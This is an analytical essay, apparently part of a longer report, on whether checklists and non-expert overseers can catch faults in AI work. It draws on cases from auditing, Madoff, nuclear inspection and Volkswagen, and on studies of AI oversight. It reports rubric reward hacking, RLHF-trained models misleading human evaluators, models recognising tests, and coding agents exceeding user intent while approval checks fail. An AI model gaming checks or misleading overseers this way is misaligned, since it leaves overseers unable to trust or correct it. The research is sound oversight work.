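None of the people in these experiments had a checklist written by an expert. A limited search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no controlled trial in which people used such a checklist to judge a current AI model's work, in code review or any other field, though such trials may exist elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a related gap, the lack of any known studies on how human overseers could keep pace with the amount of work automated AI research produces.

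Code review would be a good place to start, because researchers can plant bugs and count how many of them reviewers find. *AIRA* (2026) gives reviewers a checklist for AI-written code, on which they mark each item as pass, fail or unknown. For the most important checks, an unknown counts as a provisional fail until someone has tested the running program. This rule would help with a weakness of the child-illness chart, where a nurse who missed the signs of pneumonia recorded a mild illness. But a layperson might mark so many items unknown that almost everything failed. The studies in *AIRA* do not settle this, because they scanned code for faults and did not test how well reviewers used the list. The largest comparison covered 1,910 files from projects attributed to AI systems or to human programmers.

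*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models, not people, reviewed code with planted bugs. They found between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the subject was. In one function, the bug was the wrong method for estimating a rate between known values. In all five reviews in one experiment, the AI questioned whether the data were in order and then declared the code correct. A reviewer with a written specification naming the right method would have known what to look for, but someone who knew the subject would have had to write that specification.

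Checklists do not help every AI judge. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that on one set of tasks, checklists brought two models' judgements closer to those of people but moved a third model's further away. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) involves non-experts, but they guide a model as it writes software requirements rather than act as judges. The study measures success by how close they come to the result an expert would get.

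The second study by Recchia and colleagues could become the missing trial with one main change. Experts in each subject would write a general checklist before seeing the AI system's answers, so that the checklist could not reveal the solutions. One group of participants would use the checklist, a second would receive only the AI system's answer, and a third would do their own research before seeing that answer.

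Such a trial would take a lot of time with a current model. GPT-4 made 12 errors in 48 questions, but a model that was right 95% of the time would need about 240 questions to make as many. At 20 minutes each, that is 80 hours of work for every participant. Researchers could instead plant errors, as Irons and colleagues did, or choose questions that the model often gets wrong. Either method would give overseers more errors than they would see in ordinary work, so researchers would have to report missed errors and false alarms separately before anyone could estimate whether the checklist would beat the baseline in practice.

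## What happens when the party being checked knows the list

Nobody had trained the AI models in those experiments to get past the participants' checks. Elsewhere, an overseer may face a party that knows the checks and gains by passing them. Auditors and inspectors have long worked under these conditions. AI developers now create them too, by training models on the same kind of rubric that overseers use to judge the results. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a pass, even if the model never reads the rubric or intends to deceive anyone.

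### Fraud questionnaires

Auditors check a company's accounts, but its managers know far more about the business than the auditors do. Some auditors use a red-flag questionnaire, which lists warning signs of fraud such as dishonest managers. In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus compared auditors who used one with auditors who did not, on one case with fraud and one without. Those who used the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. The questionnaire made no clear difference in the case without fraud, but in the fraud case the auditors who used it did worse than those who did not.

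Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found something similar. They gave 69 auditors a fraud case from the enforcement work of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors rated the risk of fraud and then planned their audit tests. Some had a standard checklist of risks, and some had a standard programme of tests. Those with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it, even though the case involved fraud. Those with the standard programme planned less effective tests than those without it, judged against a benchmark that experts had approved, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

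Auditors who saw a higher risk were more inclined to call in a specialist. If a checklist makes a fraud look ordinary, they may therefore not consult the person most likely to recognise it. Similarly, a list of diagnoses made the students in Berlin more confident even when it left out the right one.

One explanation for these results is dilution. A long questionnaire mixes a few alarming answers with many harmless ones, and the harmless ones make the case seem less worrying, just as strengths offset faults in Dawes's formulas. In later experiments, auditors with a decision aid were more prone to this effect than auditors without one, even when the risk of fraud was high.

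Nobody in these experiments adjusted the accounts to fit the questionnaire. Real managers can, because the auditing standards that set out the risk categories are public. If they did, even fewer answers would look alarming. The participants were also trained auditors, and a layperson would probably find it even harder to see which three answers out of forty mattered.

### The Madoff examinations

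Bernard Madoff ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while claiming to have earned it by trading. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about him and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but did not find the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's Inspector General, describes what went wrong. Corruption does not seem to have been the reason. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any staff member had an improper connection with Madoff that influenced their work.

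Inexperience was part of the reason. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes the report as finding that staff "did not have much experience in equity and options trading" and came from general litigation. According to Kotz, the teams that examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005 caught him in contradictions, asked him about them and accepted implausible answers. They concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, although the complaints questioned whether he was trading at all. Several private firms with no power to demand documents looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Some did not believe he could be trading options in such volumes, because they saw no sign of anyone on the other side of the trades.

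It took expertise to see that Madoff's options trading was implausible, but much less to check whether his trades existed. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), an independent clearing agency, kept records that would have shown them. The SEC came close to checking several times:

- In 1992, examiners wanted DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In one of the later examinations, they drafted a letter asking a securities industry body for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
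- In the other, they asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use about certain trades, and it reported no activity in his account for that period. An assistant director decided that this needed no follow-up.
- Enforcement staff asked the industry body whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. It reported that he held none, and they took no further steps.
- In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. Nobody called DTC.

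This case can reasonably be read as support for the optimistic view of checklists. A single checklist item requiring examiners to get the trading records directly from DTC would probably have exposed the fraud in 1992, and a careful layperson could have followed it. But someone with experience would have had to write that item. A senior SEC examiner quoted by Insurance Journal (2009) explained that people who are stealing money will not hesitate to create false records, which is why the confirmation has to come from someone else.

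The line would also have needed instructions for acting on the answer. Staff twice received independent evidence that Madoff was not trading as he claimed, and did nothing with it. Kotz's office was considering a rule requiring examiners to verify a sample of trades with third parties whenever there are specific allegations of fraud. It was also considering more training and assigning people with relevant skills, so it did not expect the rule to be enough by itself.

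The SEC's failed examinations of Madoff may have done more harm than no examinations would have. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring. An overseer who uses an inadequate checklist can mislead everyone who relies on their approval.

### Iraq's undeclared sites and Volkswagen's test mode

Madoff's examiners asked too few questions about what he showed them, whereas nuclear inspectors in Iraq followed a procedure that covered only what Iraq had declared.

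The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons obliged Iraq to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991 the IAEA's inspectors mainly confirmed that the declared material was still where it should be. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme.

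In the simple model's terms, item accuracy for the declared material may have been excellent, but coverage of the secret programme was zero. A similar fault appeared when an AI agent checked its research runs against its own incomplete schedule, because there too the party under inspection had decided what there was to inspect.

The IAEA then began to ask whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice or less. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which are hard to remove and can reveal undeclared work. These powers apply only in countries that have accepted them, and interpreting a swab takes a specialist laboratory.

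US regulators tested car emissions under publicly known conditions, running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised these conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

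Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were not looking for cheating and did not know about the software. Regulators followed up their results, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The researchers needed to know how to measure exhaust gases but did not need to understand how the car had passed its test. They also had a clear outcome to measure, which an overseer of a long argument or a research plan often lacks.

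AI models can also sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently as a result.

### Why training favours work that passes

Training can make a model good at passing a rubric without anyone intending it. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge model scores each answer against the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

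Suppose that 20 of a model's first 100 answers are good. The judge model passes all 20 and catches 90% of the 80 bad ones, so 8 bad answers also pass. If training continued until the model gave only answers like the 28 that passed, about 71% of its answers would be good, up from 20%. But its remaining bad answers would all be the kind that the judge model passes, so the share of bad answers it catches would fall from 90% to zero, even though neither the judge model nor the rubric had changed.

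Real training is more gradual, but the example shows why an overseer's item accuracy may be much lower on a trained model's work than on the work used to measure that accuracy. It also shows why quality can rise at first. But if bad answers that pass are easier to produce than good ones, or score slightly higher, further training later favours them. Quality may then fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward hacking.

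Yang, Guo and colleagues observed both stages in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained small models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. With their largest model, the score Claude gave on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

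The stronger judge may also be wrong, but consistent harshness would not explain why its score fell while the other judge's rose. Late in training, the answers had also become largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied checklist items about structure but added little content.

A weak judge model is only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. For each item that an answer newly passed during training, they asked three leading models whether the pass was deserved. The table shows how often all three judged it undeserved.

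| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. In about 36% of all mistakes, the judge credited an answer that met only part of an item, such as one that named a drug when the item also required the dose. In about 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim.

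A layperson applying a rubric could easily make the same mistakes, especially the last, because it takes knowledge to see that two similar claims differ. The first kind is easier to prevent, because anyone can split an item that covers both a drug and its dose into two, though this makes the list longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a model can exploit a rubric even when the judge applies it well. They compared answers from a medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

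The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including things such as facts or warnings, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. An overseer using such a rubric would have approved the decline in accuracy as an improvement.

This evidence is limited because all the judges were AI models, and a group of doctors might have preferred the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of settings. Both studies came largely from one company, Scale AI, and used models far smaller than the leading ones. However, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced reward hacking another way, by deliberately giving a judge model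 known biases. In 2025, Yun He and colleagues had already seen models mislead the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. The effect is probably real, but its size in the strongest current systems is unclear.

### Convincing the people who check

Models can also be trained to win their human overseers' approval. Developers often ask people to rate a model's outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the best-known early test of whether this training misleads people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

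| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, from general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The programming experiment is the closest to a case where the model knows the checklist. Wen and colleagues observed that their evaluators checked each program with two or three simple tests, and therefore rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. It learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones, were difficult to read, and avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

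Later work casts doubt on the size of these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious flaws. During training, the stories were cut so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained the answer. The model that scored the answers did not see the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran one story experiment with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

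The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the other story experiment, or the programming experiment, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. But the flawed experiment is still informative about a severe capability gap. If the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and the model cannot find the right ones, the model can improve its score only by becoming more convincing.

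Current AI systems can be very convincing even without such training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change online participants' political opinions. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions raised participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, using the AI system that had beaten them, did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive.

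The experts in this study did the persuading, so the study does not show that AI can persuade experts about their own subjects. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. This is concerning for overseers, who by definition know less than the system. Participants were also largely unable to tell when a claim was inaccurate. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

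Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An organisation could therefore limit how much an AI system writes in defence of its work. A layperson can enforce a word limit, like the one Kenton and colleagues set for their AI critic. But a limit may cut out evidence the overseer needs, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion, not the approval of faulty work.

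Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is little help to an overseer who approves the work the same afternoon, but it suggests that a second look after a delay might improve decisions that can wait.

### Which remedies still work for a weaker overseer

Unannounced checks help when it takes time to hide a fault. A country cannot easily dismantle an enrichment plant and clean up every trace in 24 hours. But an unannounced laboratory test would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software would have recognised the test just as quickly as a scheduled one. An AI system does not need advance notice either, so the check has to look like ordinary work. The simplest way to ensure this is for overseers to select outputs after the system has produced them for real users, so that there is no separate test to recognise.

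Random sampling prevents the party being checked from knowing which outputs people will check, even if it knows how many. Drawing a sample takes no expertise. People should select the outputs at random rather than let the AI system choose them, for the same reason that examiners should not have taken DTC's records from Madoff.

It can, however, limit itself to a few serious faults. If only one of 1,000 outputs is harmful, a random check of 50 will include it 5% of the time. Someone who gains G by getting away with the fault and loses L when caught expects to come out ahead unless

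0.05 × L > 0.95 × G

so the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. Prison may be such a penalty for a fraudster. In training, developers could give a very low score to a harmful output that they catch. Once a system is in use, it is unclear what would deter it, and an organisation that cannot accept even one such fault has to check everything.

Sampling also doesn't improve an overseer's ability to judge the outputs sampled. The chance of catching a particular fault is the share of outputs sampled multiplied by the chance of recognising the fault. If a system's remaining faults are the ones laypeople do not recognise, a layperson has almost no chance of catching them, however large the sample is. An expert may therefore have to examine the sample, even if a layperson can draw it.

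Hidden items work like random sampling. Suppose experts write 100 items and the overseer draws 10 at random for each piece of work. Someone who has neglected 20 of the 100 requirements has about a 10% chance of escaping detection, provided the overseer answers the items correctly. The whole pool can even be public, because the only safe strategy is to meet every requirement. The method still misses any fault the 100 items don't cover.

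Hiding items works less well during training, because a model that trains for long enough is eventually scored on every item. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items from the reward at every step. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score for the largest model by 1 to 2 points on medical questions and 6 to 7 on science. But quality still declined. On science questions it fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method.

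Items that repeat each other weaken the method further. If three items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the chance that all three are removed is only one in eight. Removing similar items as a group raised that chance to one in two and gave better results.

Checklist items are more useful for oversight if they never affect training. Yang and colleagues noticed the decline only because they had a second judge whose scores were not used to train the model. An organisation could have experts write two rubrics, use one for training and keep the other for overseers. The overseers could then see the two sets of scores diverge without understanding the subject, although they would need reliable grades on both rubrics. But if developers repeatedly choose the model version that scores best on the second rubric, that rubric gradually becomes a target too.

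Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects at that stage, and mentions tests that apply rubrics to deceptive answers to impossible tasks. These tests suit a weaker overseer because, once an expert has confirmed that a task is impossible, a layperson can tell that a rubric is faulty if it passes an answer that claims success, even without understanding the answer.

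Evidence from third parties helps a weaker overseer most, because it can replace a hard judgement with a comparison. DTC's records, road measurements and surface swabs could all contradict the inspected party's claims without relying on its explanation. For AI work, an overseer could compare the reported results with logs that the system cannot edit, or have someone else rerun the code. Such a comparison could expose the AI-written papers that claimed work their agents had not done.

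Another AI model is a weaker third party because models tend to make the same errors. The method also works only when there is an outside record to compare against. A court database can confirm that a case exists, but no record can show whether a legal argument is sound or a research plan is safe. In those cases, the overseer has to find someone who can judge the work, or ask the system for a claim that somebody can check.

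## Whether overseers carry out the checks they are given

Looking up a case takes no legal training, but Kotchka did not do it. Random samples and outside records also help only if somebody draws the samples and reads the records. Neglected checks are hard to detect because a ticked box looks the same whether or not anyone did the work. One Texas hospital recorded full compliance with a surgical checklist while its teams completed less than a third of the items. People who oversee machines have additional reasons to neglect their checks.

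### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias affects even people who could have found the fault themselves. In an experiment discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

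| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they had the image and the training to read it. A real product might make fewer errors than this one, but radiologists might then trust it more.

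Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which every doctor had received such training. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases, which the protocol describes as errors a trained doctor should be able to identify.

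The newsletter AI-Rx reports that this group averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

### Waiting for a rare fault

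The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People who supervise AI coding agents are in a similar position. These agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission before doing anything risky.

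*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. In 720 of them, Codex would have exceeded the limits within which it could act freely. A person would normally have had to approve each of these, but OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead, and it rejected seven. A person with the same standards would have approved about 100 requests for every one they rejected.

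Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

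The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Anthropic also used the result to justify letting an AI classifier approve actions in place of users. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands four times as often, they would still miss nearly half.

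The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People rejected only six of the 116 it allowed, so having humans check those as well would have added almost nothing. This is good evidence for having AI carry out checks that humans set. Much like a judge model with a rubric, the classifier applies more than 20 rules about what to block, and users can change them.

An earlier version of the classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic cautioned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, but the company's later experiment suggests that such review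 may be rare.

### More work than anyone can read

AI systems can also produce more work than their overseers have time to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

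*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, reports that the amount of code regular contributors submitted to public AI projects rose by a median of 183% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

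These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code (2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). The calculation is rough, and fewer comments for the same amount of code could also mean that the code needs fewer corrections. For changes without signs of AI use, the share that received a human review stayed at about 80% throughout, so an organisation that recorded only whether a review had taken place would have seen no decline.

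Some users switch off approval requests because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and identifies user approval as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside to run. Even a user who read every such request carefully could approve a harmful one.

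### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's main argument was that automation gives operators less practice but requires more skill of them, because the cases left over are the unusual ones. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work and take over when it fails. With less practice, an overseer who once knew the work well may slowly become more like a layperson with a checklist.

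A procedure that lets people work without expertise may also stop them from acquiring any. In 2008 the accounting researchers Carlin Dowling, Stewart Leech and Robyn Moroney compared auditors whose firms used software that prescribed much of the audit with auditors whose software left them more freedom. Those with the more restrictive software did worse at identifying a client's business risks for themselves. The firms may also have differed in hiring and training, so the software may not be the cause.

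AI assistance had a similar effect on learning in randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Among developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, those who used AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They were not significantly faster on average.

### How people answer AI agents' requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in its earlier account. A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, since OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99% of the requests it received. Responses to the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment are much better evidence of whether users are careless, because the right answer was always to refuse.

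Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or they may change their minds about what they want. A plan also describes the user's own project, usually in ordinary language, while a command can be hard even for a programmer to interpret. If this is why users reject plans more often than commands, overseers would do better with a few requests about goals than with hundreds about individual commands.

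Many users have stopped answering some or all permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told it not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

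Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code work without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic interprets this as a shift to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. That can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but intervening is too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a database.

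*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. One interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach, but could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

People who check one thing carefully may neglect another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. These answers are self-reported. Heavy users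 may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the task must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

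- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must also confirm each identification separately. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

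These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do but not what share of faults they must catch, so regulators and companies still have to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight.

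### A completed list or a test of the overseer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess whether human oversight complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An assessor could turn the article into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period, then count the faults the overseers detect and the bad decisions they correctly override.

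| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What a good result shows | The organisation has provided the listed training, information and controls | These overseers caught faults in this setting |
| What it costs | Relatively little | Careful studies by people trained in psychology or a similar field, perhaps repeated when the system or staff change |
| Main weakness | Nobody may have checked whether the overseers catch anything | The result may not apply to another workplace |

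A completed checklist is weak evidence that overseers carry out their checks, because most of its items describe what the overseers have been given. The doctors misled by planted errors had received training, so an assessor could truthfully have ticked that box. Anthropic's testers could see and refuse each command, which would satisfy an item about being able to intervene, but they approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

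Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by testing overseers when the checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but organisations whose paperwork satisfied the checklist would not be tested, even if their overseers performed badly. Testing some of these organisations at random would be safer. Langer and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed standard for identifying some faults. People define fairness in several ways that cannot all be satisfied at once, so a test can't simply count the unfair decisions an overseer catches.

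### Responsibility without real control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

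Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that oversight may become "procedural theater". He reports that in his own research, tools that gave people direct answers made them more reliant over time, and they were then less able to detect even obvious errors.

One reply is that a checklist at least establishes who is responsible and leaves a record. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, governance documents give people authority and duties, and an organisation without evidence may be unable to tell whether a safeguard worked. Responsibility may also improve the checking. In experiments by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1996, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

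But the Mondaq commentary warns that an approval record may not show what the reviewer saw or whether they made an independent judgement. Its example is a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. If something goes wrong, the record mainly identifies someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could not control.

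Green's criticism is therefore convincing where nobody has measured what the overseers catch. Naming a responsible person is still worthwhile, as long as the person has the time and authority to refuse, and the organisation tests whether they find faults.

### Examining the people who approved the work

AI developers now face this problem in their own research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work, where "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it.

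An audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because something suggests that people paid little attention.
2. They study the code, results and records before telling the team.
3. The people who directed or accepted the work attend a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
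4. The auditors ask about the design, the code, the research process, the findings and the analysis. At least one person must be able to answer on each important point, but nobody has to know everything.
5. The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fails.

After a failure, the team would have to stop developing the work, and the company could not release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release work, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams could appeal, and the company could not discipline individuals for failing, so that people would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

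Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share p of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

Under the proposal, a team fails if its AI system produces research that nobody on the team can explain, because a capability gap that severe is treated as a reason to stop. But Bodkin and colleagues do not expect anyone to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry understands, so a team could pass while knowing little about why its model behaves as it does. The method can reveal that overseers no longer understand the work, but it needs expert auditors, so it does not let laypeople judge that work.

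Passing an audit also does not prove that a team would catch a fault. People can understand a design well and still approve a bad change to it when they are busy. Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit. The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time. Its results would not restrict development.

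### Planting errors to measure follow-through

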